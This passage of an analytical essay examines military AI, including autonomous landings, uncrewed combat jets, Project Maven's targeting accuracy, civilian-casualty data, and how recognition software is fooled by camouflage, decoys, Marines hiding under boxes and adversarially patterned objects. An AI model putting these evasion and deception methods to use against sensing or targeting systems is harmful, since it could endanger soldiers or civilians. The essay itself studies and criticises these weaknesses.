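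Outside such conditions the runway can look quite different. Acubed's *Wayfinding, Day or Night* explains that a camera at night records lights, in several patterns, instead of painted edges. The team trained one model to handle both day and night images. In another project, with the US aviation regulator, a system spotted a runway from almost five kilometres away even though that runway was not in its training set, according to a company account in Future Transport-News. *LARD 2.0* (2026) considers landing by vision alone technically feasible, but notes that studies of it typically rely on private data or a single simulator. Imaging and Machine Vision Europe reports that Airbus has since combined cameras with laser sensors and satellite positioning.

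### The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A

The US Air Force is now buying unmanned jets that are flown by software and carry missiles. In June 2026 it ordered production versions of two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The jets are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, carry extra sensors and weapons, and take risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* reports that the Air Force plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000.

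Both types first flew in 2025. A YFQ-42A crashed early in 2026, and flights stopped and later resumed, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). The Air Force buys the flying software separately, and three companies are competing to supply it. The Air Force expects to name the main supplier by summer 2027, a year after it ordered the aircraft.

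In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The aircraft's software searched for the target, locked on and worked out an intercept course, according to *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (New Atlas, 2026). A human supervisor on the ground then gave the order to fire, and the computer released the missile. New Atlas calls the missile live, but *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) cites an Air Force spokesperson who said it was inert. The YFQ-42A later fired the same type of missile from an internal bay, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 1 December 2026).

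In both tests the target existed only as data. The tests could therefore show that an order reaches the missile and that the aircraft releases it properly, but not whether the sensors would distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner.

The Air Force's statement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), says the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator authorises every release. It also quotes a general who says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself within limits that a pilot has set. These claims are compatible, but the human order is a rule of the programme, and the software already carries out most of the steps before and after it. The statement does not describe what the operator saw before giving the order or how long he had. If he had only a symbol on a screen and a few seconds, he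 could do little more than confirm the software's choice.

### Flying compared with deciding to attack

A landing program works with quantities that instruments can measure, such as position, height, speed and the motion of the deck. A decision to attack a man also depends partly on measurable things, such as his position, but no instrument detects whether he is a civilian or measures how much military advantage his death would bring.

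It is also easy to check whether a landing succeeded. Testers can see whether the hook caught the wire, and in November 2013 the Navy's testers also compared the actual touchdown points with the planned ones. Easy checking matters because engineers need many trials to find rare failures. A system that fails one landing in ten would still get through 30 in a row about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so even a perfect record in Airbus's 30 autonomous landings would not rule out that failure rate. Engineers can run thousands more landings in a simulator and score them automatically.

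After an attack, a camera can confirm that the missile hit, but not that the person it hit was a lawful target. Investigators may need weeks to find out who he was, and sometimes they never do. The legal judgment also depends on what the attackers could reasonably have known at the time, so the victim's identity doesn't settle whether the decision was right. Lawyers could label past cases to train software, but they would disagree about the hard ones, and a few hundred disputed cases are much worse training data than thousands of measured landings.

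An aircraft gets constant feedback during a landing approach, so a small error in one reading hardly matters if another reading arrives a hundredth of a second later. A weapon can also keep observing before it fires, which helps if the person it is watching does something revealing, but ten minutes of video may be as ambiguous as one. A sentry gun can at least ask for a password and record the response, which a jet several kilometres up can't do. Once the jet's missile has hit someone, later readings can't correct a mistake.

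The X-47B could also abandon a landing safely. If the hook missed the wires, the aircraft could take off again and make another attempt. After the computer fault, it had enough fuel to reach Wallops Island. An attacker can also fall back on not shooting. That is sometimes dangerous, for example when an enemy aircraft is about to fire, but often the attacker loses only an opportunity.

A weapon lacks a reliable signal that it should hold fire. The X-47B's two healthy computers could detect the third one's fault because all three should have produced matching results. If three computers run the same recognition model on the same image of a farmer, they will all produce the same label, and their agreement will look like confirmation even if the label is wrong. Three different models would catch more mistakes, but they would all still lack any information missing from the image.

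Finally, the sea and wind can make a carrier landing difficult, but nobody was trying to deceive the aircraft or jam its satellite signals off the coast of Virginia in 2013. The carrier even transmitted its position to the aircraft. In war, soldiers use camouflage and decoys, fighters may dress as civilians, and an enemy can jam satellite signals to make navigation harder. Engineers have ways around jamming, and some strike drones navigate by comparing the ground below them with stored images. This works because the true position of the ground can be recorded in advance, but there is no similar record of who is a lawful target.

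### From landing to choosing targets

The X-47B's flight trials are weak evidence that an aircraft able to land on a carrier will soon be able to choose targets. Its landings demonstrated navigation and control, and choosing targets requires different information. According to the Center for the Study of the Drone, the four years of tests demonstrated shipboard and non-combat operations, such as deck handling, landing and refuelling in the air. In 2013 Defense Media Network expected the programme to lead to an operational combat aircraft within a decade, but the drone the Navy has since been preparing for its carriers, the MQ-25, is a tanker, according to FlightGlobal. That was a decision about what to buy and does not prove that a combat version was impossible.

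The inference is more plausible for air combat than for attacks on the ground. A fighter jet is a military objective by nature, radar can measure its speed and height, and there may be few civilian aircraft in a war zone. Software that attacked only fast military jets in closed airspace would need much less context than software that attacked people in a village. It could still encounter an airliner that had strayed off course or a jet from a neutral country, and someone would have to update it when a ceasefire began.

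Automatic flight can also lead indirectly to automatic targeting. A remotely piloted drone needs a constant radio link, while an aircraft that flies itself can keep flying when an enemy jams the link. But if a person must approve each shot, the aircraft cannot attack until the link returns. As these aircraft get better at flying alone, the need for human approval will look more like the weak point, and commanders may want to remove it even if the software is no better at judging targets.

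The best argument that software could one day judge targets is that flying was also once thought to need human judgement. As late as 2011, NAVAIR wrote that naval aviators flew the vast majority of carrier operations manually and by eye. A sceptic could have said then that no machine would ever match a pilot's feel for the deck, and the X-47B would have proved him wrong two years later. The claim that software will never be able to judge a target is a similar prediction, and such predictions have often been wrong.

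A pilot uses his eyes and experience to judge where the deck is. For the Navy's X-47B, engineers replaced that judgement with a measurement, which they could do because they were free to put a receiver on the ship. To do the same for targeting, they would need a signal from the people and objects that a weapon might attack. Armies already have partial versions, such as radio transponders that identify friendly aircraft and the red cross on an ambulance. These help a weapon avoid some mistakes, but enemy soldiers have every reason not to carry a transponder. A missing signal does not make anyone a lawful target, because civilians such as farmers don't carry transponders either.

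## Project Maven and the accuracy of military image recognition

Without such a signal, armies have to look for targets in pictures, and by 2017 the US military had far more pictures than its staff could look at. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the subject, describes five people watching drone video all day and still missing a lot. On 26 April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work signed a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which set up a small team to apply machine learning to the problem.

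According to GovConWire, the team's first task was to provide algorithms for "object detection, classification, and alerts". Colonel Drew Cukor, the marine who ran the project, said that summer that it would start with 38 classes of objects, the Department of Defense reported. A later department budget document lists person, vehicle and weapon as examples.

Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, reports that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use Maven for targeting people and objects. The Pentagon, however, presented it as help for overworked analysts, a job that needs the same software as targeting.

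Maven was first deployed in Somalia at the end of 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special forces found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

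### From a label to a strike

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held one evening in 2020 at their base in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images, suggested a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. Once they decided that the program was right, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

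The US armed forces now do this with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one digital map. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a March 2026 video in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed how the system finds possible targets and moves them into a workflow for commanders to consider. The platform also includes language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Manson told Bateman that these speed up the steps towards a decision but do not find targets in the images.

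Maven therefore has a human in the loop and is not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". How much control this gives the person depends on what they do before approving the algorithm's output. Kraus quotes an officer who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

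The volume of targets helps explain the officer's haste. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, told Manson that the US could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised this to 1,000, and language models to 5,000. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cites the agency's former director, who said that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

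If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had to check 5,000 targets a day, each would have just under three minutes per target. In that time, a person can confirm that a target is a tank but can rarely find out who is in the house next to it. The Pentagon may well assign more than 20 people.

### The published accuracy figures

Maven's early results varied widely. In December 2017 analysts in the Middle East tried it on video from a small drone called ScanEagle. According to UAS Vision, it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent after just over a week and several software updates. Manson's book gives much lower figures for the first generation of models in new terrain, under 30 per cent and at times under 10 per cent.

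The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell to less than 30 per cent in snow. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) repeats the numbers but applies them to objects in general, and attributes the drop to bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars gives the same figure of under 30 per cent for deserts like western Iraq's, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

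"Correct 60 per cent of the time" could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks, or that 60 of every 100 objects it called tanks were tanks. The first meaning leaves out how often Maven mistook other objects for tanks. A system that finds 60 tanks and also marks 200 tractors is much less reliable than one that finds 60 tanks and marks five tractors. The news accounts do not give the number of false positives or how many images the testers used.

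The figure for snow probably reflects the training pictures as well as the weather. Manson told Bateman that Maven was not adapted to snow, tanks or Ukraine when Russia invaded in February 2022. Engineers collected more satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and Maven began to find things. This resembles the jump from 60 to 80 per cent in 2017. A recognition model can improve quickly when its engineers have pictures of the place where it will be used, but an army can't always get those pictures before it starts shooting.

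An Air Force experiment with a different program illustrates the problem better than the Maven figures do. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of the experiment. Engineers first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 per cent.

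The 90 per cent was the program's confidence, not a measured success rate. If that number had been reliable, about 10 of every 100 labels would have been wrong, rather than about 75. A threshold of 0.8, like the one in the first section, would have stopped few of these errors, because the program also gave its wrong answers high scores. Engineers call such a difference between training images and later ones distribution shift, and researchers have since studied it in controlled tests. Simpson's account is only a general's recollection of one trial, and he qualified the number with "maybe", but it is still useful because he explains what had changed between the good result and the bad one.

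All these figures are now old. The models in use in 2026 are presumably better, but outsiders have little evidence to judge them by. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Military Times and Airwars were still using the 2024 numbers in March 2026. Military Times also quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who says that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate for different software in a different war, so it can't be used to update the Maven figures.

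### When targets are rare

Even a system far more accurate than any of these can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in an area are fighters, and a recognition system correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of everyone else. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but also 49 of the other 980 people (5 per cent). So 49 of the 68 people it flags, or 72 per cent, are not fighters.

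The system has not become less accurate. It makes few mistakes per person, but there are 49 times as many non-fighters as fighters for it to make mistakes about. If p is the proportion of fighters, h the share of fighters the system flags and e the share of others it flags by mistake, the proportion of flagged people who are not fighters is:

e(1 − p) / [e(1 − p) + hp]

With the same system and more fighters among the 1,000 people, the result changes completely:

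| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |

A test on a set of images, half of them of fighters, would match the third row. The tester could truthfully report that 95 per cent of the people flagged were fighters. If an army then used the system in a village like the one in the first row, nearly three in four of the people flagged would be non-fighters. To reduce that share to 10 per cent while still finding 19 of the 20 fighters, the system would have to classify 99.8 per cent of the non-fighters correctly.

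A human check helps if the reviewer actually examines each image. Suppose he reviews all 68 flagged people and correctly classifies 84 per cent of each group, which was the soldiers' score on tanks. He approves about 16 of the 19 fighters and about 8 of the 49 others. A third of the people he approves are still not fighters, compared with 72 per cent if he accepts every flag without checking. This calculation assumes that his mistakes are independent of the software's, but they probably are not, because he sees the same blurred image with a box already drawn around the man.

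The same arithmetic explains why some planners are more relaxed about errors at sea. Manson has heard the argument that in a war over Taiwan, commercial ships and small civilian boats would have had time to leave, so everything in a given section of water would be hostile. Software that can only detect that something is there might then be good enough. This would put the commander in the bottom row of the table if the civilians have in fact left. The software can't check whether they have, just as the sentry guns in Korea couldn't, and the commander's own ships may also be in the area.

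### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven has been in Somalia longer than almost anywhere else, and fighters there live among a much larger civilian population. In November 2026 the American news site The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, published an investigation of what happened after Maven arrived. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), dates Maven's arrival at the Baledogle airbase to December 2017, based on Manson's reporting. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

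The investigation compares the two years before that month with the two years after it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the first period and 153 in the second. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Civilians were reported killed or injured in roughly one strike in seven before Maven and more than one in five afterwards.

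More strikes account for much of this rise. Before Maven there were about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this estimate, the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The change from one strike in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (31 or more of 153) could easily be due to chance, because the samples are small.

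It is unclear whether Maven caused the increase in strikes. The Intercept notes that more strikes would fit Maven's goals of finding more targets and acting on them faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The government loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without image recognition.

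There is also some doubt about how much Maven was used. According to Kraus, its first users in Somalia disconnected it, so for part of the "after" period it may not have influenced some or even most strikes. Shabibi says it remains classified which strikes Maven assisted.

The casualty data have weaknesses too. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars draws on official statements, local news, photographs and social media, and that its estimates of civilian deaths were up to 6,800 per cent higher than those of the US command for Africa. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* points out that the database mixes declared US strikes with alleged ones, and that blaming the US for other countries' strikes can create an apparent escalation. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that much of the information from before 2019 came from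 another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. If one organisation found a larger share of the deaths than the other, the comparison would be skewed.

The investigation cannot separate Maven's effect from the other changes, and The Intercept acknowledges that establishing AI's role across a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible". The word "when" in the headline suggests more than the data can support. The investigation still found no evidence of reduced harm, which matters because Maven's supporters often promise fewer civilian deaths. However, the data can't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths during a campaign that had become more violent for other reasons.

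The article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's account mentions no reply from Palantir on the Somali figures.

A better study would need a record of which strikes used Maven, under which rules and in which district. Even the military may not have such a record, and without one it cannot find out whether Maven makes its strikes more accurate. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had said that Maven's algorithms helped to identify the targets of that night's raids. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said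 there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described.

### A correct label and a lawful target

The calculation with 1,000 people favoured the software because it assumed that a camera could recognise a fighter. The errors in the table were random, and a better model would make fewer of them. The farmer with a rifle from the first section is a different problem. A model that labels him "person" and "weapon" is correct on both counts, but neither label shows whether he is a fighter. More training on the same labels would only raise the model's confidence in them.

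US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria one night in October 2019, with most of their surveillance trained on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, Shabibi writes, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that the men in the vehicle were farm workers going home from an olive press. He lost an arm, and his two friends died.

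The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has not released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven made no error that an accuracy test would count. It correctly identified a vehicle that people had missed, just as it had found the person in the bushes in Somalia. The mistake was to infer that a vehicle near the raid was an enemy vehicle. Without Maven, the commander might never have known about the car, so better detection may have led to the deaths, though on another night it could have warned him that a family was driving into the line of fire.

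People make the same kind of inference without any software, as American drone operators did in Kabul in 2021. One of Maven's early team members told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". That may already be true of spotting things in good conditions. The tank figures don't show whether it is true of deciding who may be attacked, because they only measure labelling.

Maven uses more than images. Its map combines well over a hundred data feeds, and an intercepted phone call may reveal something a picture cannot. This additional data is the best reason to think that such a system could do more than label objects. It also makes the system depend on whatever the feeds contain, including old information.

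On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped pick the target. They had received no official explanation by late March. Former officials have blamed people rather than AI.

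A recognition model could have correctly identified the building as a building, regardless of who or what chose the coordinates. Some of the missing context was visible in satellite images, which show that a wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. Nobody could have learned from the wall alone that there were children behind it, but they could have learned this from the school's website.

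The Pentagon used to employ more people to look for such things. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians went from 40 staff to nine in early 2025, and that a defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection". Maven could become one, because a computer can compare a set of coordinates with a list of schools in a fraction of a second. In Minab, that check would have helped more than sharper image recognition, if someone had kept the list up to date.

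## Tests of recognition under changed conditions and deception

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre describes how eight US Marines got past a robot that was supposed to detect people. The robot was part of Squad X, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, and was meant to warn soldiers in a city when someone was approaching. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot before it detected him.

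Business Insider reports that the Marines placed the robot in the centre of a traffic circle and that it detected none of the eight who approached it. Two of them somersaulted towards it for 300 metres. Two more approached under a cardboard box, giggling audibly the whole time, according to Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story. Another held parts of a fir tree in front of him.

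The Marines in the training data had been walking, so the software could do well in training by learning a pattern such as an upright shape with moving legs. This is an inference from what the robot missed, because nobody has published its scores. Root told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. Scharre calls such software brittle, and WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) identifies this brittleness as a theme of his book.

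The video presumably showed a cardboard box crossing a traffic circle, and a human guard would have known that boxes don't move on their own. The picture contained both the detail and the context, but the training had not prepared the software to use them, so neither a sharper camera nor an intelligence report would have helped the robot.

The test was small, with only eight attempts. A robot that detected 30 per cent of people who approached in such ways would still miss eight in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). Some of the Marines worked in pairs, so there were fewer than eight independent attempts. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what such systems could do by 2023.

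### How much video is in a training set

If the camera recorded 30 frames a second for eight hours a day, six days of filming gave the robot's engineers more than five million frames. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, because a man walking at 1.4 metres a second moves less than five centimetres between them.

The number of places, seasons, postures and camera angles in a training set is a better guide to its contents than the number of frames. At 30 frames a second, 800,000 frames can amount to less than seven and a half hours of video. If a crew filmed it all on two dry afternoons in June, it contains no snow, the condition in which Maven did so badly.

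A test can also mislead if its images are nearly identical to the training images. Neighbouring video frames look much alike, so if engineers divide them randomly between training and testing, the model's score will mainly reflect memorization. *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of drone images for training and testing, avoids this by keeping all frames from any one video in the same set. Buyers of military software should ask whether the seller did the same.

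### Household objects at odd angles

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and IBM studied distribution shift with chairs and teapots. Most recognition models of the 2010s were trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs from Flickr and similar sites. People who post pictures online tend to photograph chairs upright and plates in kitchens, and a model can rely on these patterns without learning much about chairs or plates.

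For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid freelancers to photograph objects at home. To keep photographers' usual habits out of the pictures, the workers followed an app's instructions on how to turn each object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. The team discarded about half of the submissions, leaving 50,000 photographs. Leading models that had scored up to 97 per cent on ImageNet scored only 50 to 55 per cent on these, according to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*. Training models on half of the new photographs before testing them on the other half raised their scores only slightly.

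*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes the team for giving the models whole, cluttered photographs, although the models were built to label a single object. If a model named the lamp behind the chair, the test counted that as an error. Part of the drop may therefore have come from the clutter rather than the odd angles. This makes the headline figure less reliable, but clutter is also a change of conditions, and one that a drone over a town will often encounter.

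The best models no longer show the 40-point drop. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2 per cent on the ObjectNet classes that ImageNet also contains, compared with 85.4 per cent on ImageNet itself. The two scores cover different lists of objects, so the small difference between them means little. Boris Katz of the MIT team had said in 2019 that more data was bringing diminishing returns, because "you can't view an object from every angle and in every context". The 2025 model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, which apparently covered enough angles and contexts.

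A model like this might also recognise a somersaulting Marine. The DARPA exercise is therefore out of date as evidence about the best software, but it still shows how a narrowly trained model can fail. Armies may find it hard to train their models as broadly, because the internet holds millions of pictures of chairs but few of a new missile launcher under a net, seen from 300 metres up with a thermal camera. The enemy also tries to keep such pictures scarce.

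### A turtle labelled as a rifle

Researchers can also compute a disguise for a particular recognition model, rather than improvise one as the Marines did. This is called an adversarial image. For some years such images seemed to be mainly a laboratory problem, because they usually stopped fooling the model when the angle or light changed slightly. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made solid objects that still fooled a model after such changes.

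Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. A standard recognition model labelled it "rifle" in 82 of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised the turtle in two. The same model had always recognised a printed turtle without the altered pattern. In a test with a baseball whose pattern was meant to produce the label "espresso", the model gave that label in 59 of 100 photographs and recognised the baseball in ten.

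The team had picked "rifle" at random from the model's list. In a simulation they tried ten objects with 20 wrong labels each, and on average the model assigned the chosen label in 83 per cent of views. So the effect did not depend on a resemblance between turtles and rifles.

These numbers may not hold on a battlefield. The researchers had full access to the model they were deceiving, which an enemy would normally lack unless it captured a drone with the software on board. The model was ordinary for its time. At a distance where an object covers only a dozen pixels, its surface pattern would probably blur.

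An engineer who had tested the model only on ordinary printed turtles would have reported a perfect score and missed the turtle that scored 2 per cent. ObjectNet's photographs varied at random, so the average score on them was a fair estimate for other random photographs. It would not be a fair estimate against an opponent, who looks for a case that fails and can then use it repeatedly.

Missed targets and false positives endanger different people. The Marines went undetected, an error that endangers the soldiers whom the robot is guarding. The turtle caused a false positive, which could kill whoever is holding the object if a weapon fires on the label "rifle". An enemy will usually want to hide his own tanks, but he might prefer to cause false positives if he hopes to see an army kill civilians.

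### Heat, smoke and camouflage

Armies used paint, nets and branches to hide from human observers long before recognition software existed. Heat cameras defeat some of this camouflage. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) explains that a vehicle's engine, exhaust and tracks stand out in infrared even if its paint matches the trees, and that infrared is especially useful in darkness and through obscurants such as smoke. But special coatings can reduce the heat contrast with the background or break it into patches that aren't shaped like a vehicle.

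Weather can also hide a target without any deliberate deception. A parked truck heats up and cools down at a different rate from the ground beneath it, so around sunrise and sunset the two can briefly be the same temperature. The truck then fades from the heat image, however good the lens is. An ordinary camera might still show it, which is a reason to combine sensors, as the 2026 paper does with infrared, several bands of colour and polarised light. Engineers can often recover the missing detail by measuring something else.

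Heat cameras produce fewer pixels than colour cameras. The sharpest colour images in Drone-PUR are 8,000 pixels wide, while the sharpest heat images are 1,280. If both cameras covered the same angle, a person 25 pixels wide in the colour image would be four pixels wide in the heat image. By Johnson's measure from the first section, four pixels are enough to notice him but not to tell that he is a person.

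*CCDNet* (2026) reports that recent detectors perform very well on such small targets in infrared images, but that their designers have paid less attention to targets that blend into the background. The detectors also tend to be confused by objects that resemble a target. The paper proposes a network to deal with both problems. Good scores on the usual test images may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector would find an enemy who has taken trouble to hide.

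### Decoys and lookalikes

Camouflage stops a real target from matching the profile, while a decoy makes something else match it. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a simulated game that tests whether vision-language models can avoid attacking lookalikes. The models direct pursuers against whatever appears in the air. Each contact has a 70 per cent chance of being a hostile drone, a 15 per cent chance of being a bird and a 15 per cent chance of being a harmless civilian drone. The civilian drones have four rotors, like the hostile ones, so a model has to tell them apart by colour, markings and build.

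Three models played 240 games in all. They almost never attacked a bird, but each attacked civilian drones anywhere from dozens of times to the low hundreds. A bird has wings and a different outline, so the models could reject it by shape. The designers had also put marks in the images that distinguished the civilian drones, but the models often failed to act on them.

The high share of hostile drones in the game may have made this worse. Of the contacts that were not birds, 82 per cent were hostile (0.70 / 0.85), so a model that attacked every drone would usually have been right. If it did the same over a city full of delivery drones, most of its attacks would be mistakes.

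Some claims from the war in Ukraine hold that software can see through decoys, and others that it is easier to fool than a soldier. Both could be true of different software and different decoys. A wooden howitzer may look convincing on colour video but has no warm barrel or engine, so software that also used a heat image could reject a decoy that would fool a soldier with only the colour video. A small heater inside the decoy might fool the software as well. The soldier may still notice that the gun has no crew and no tyre tracks leading to it, details for which a model that only labels guns has no output.

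The Ukrainian manufacturer Ihor Matviyuk estimates that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front. His estimate concerns camouflage, and software could miss half of the real guns while rejecting most of the fake ones. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military system does not always transfer to another, and the same caution applies to praise. A fair comparison would show people and software the same mixture of real and fake guns, in the same weather, and count how many of each they attacked. Without those counts, I would not put much weight on either claim.

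An attack on a wooden decoy gun mostly wastes ammunition. Civilians are in more danger when a system mistakes an ordinary object, such as a drainpipe on the back of a pickup truck, for a weapon.

### Tests of vision-language models on drone images

A vision-language model can, in principle, report that a gun has no crew or that a man with a pipe is a plumber, but early results were modest. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 58 and 63 per cent on one set of scenes, depending on how the researchers posed the question. CLIP, an older model that matches pictures to captions, never reached 11 per cent.

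*How Well Can Vison-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (2025) describes another early test, on recognising people's intentions in pictures. GPT models could recognise praying, bullying and frustration, among other things. One of them mistook a purse for a camera but still understood what was going on. All four models tested mistook a cassock and stole, which are religious dress, for graduation robes, and so misinterpreted the scene.

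Two larger tests use images from real drones and compare the models with people. In *MM-UAVBench*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) put 5,702 multiple-choice questions to 16 models and had people answer a random tenth of the questions. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 general models on more than 18,000 multiple-choice questions and compared the models with four people who could zoom in on the images. The table gives the best score by any general model on each task.

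| Test | Task | People | Best general model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Reading signs and markings | 76.7% | 82.2% | 25% |
| Dai and colleagues | Describing features of a scene | 89.8% | 89.5% | 33% |
| Dai and colleagues | Working out intent | 88.7% | 58.2% | 25% |
| Wu and colleagues | Recognising a marked object | 98.2% | 93.7% | 25% |
| Wu and colleagues | Inferring an activity or situation | 97.4% | 78.7% | 20% |
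| Wu and colleagues | Judging headings and positions | 95.6% | 36.4% | 25% |

The models do well at naming what is there. They read signs better than people did, and the best model beat the human score on both of Dai and colleagues' counting tasks. The models do much worse at working out what someone is doing or about to do. The best model made about eight times as many errors as people did on situations (21.3 per cent against 2.6 per cent).

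The low score for headings and positions is surprising because the task seems simple. It also matters for judging intent, since whether a man is walking towards a checkpoint or away from it may be the best clue to what he wants. Dai and colleagues found that one model almost never answered that a vehicle was turning left or right, whatever the picture showed. They also describe models confusing attackers with defenders.

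### Reasons the models may be better or worse than their scores

The scores are somewhat unfair to the models. Wu and colleagues discarded a question if more than five of eight small models could answer it, so the remaining questions were harder for models than a random sample would have been. They tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and newer or larger models might do better. Dai and colleagues' human scores rest on an average of about 30 answers per task, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, too small to explain the 30-point gap on intent.

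Better perception may also close part of the gap, because some of what looks like missing context is missing detail. Among the models Wu and colleagues tested, those that perceived objects better also reasoned better, with a correlation of 0.95. More than 90 per cent of the regions that mattered for an answer each covered less than 1 per cent of the image, so a model that overlooked one small clue could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the others.

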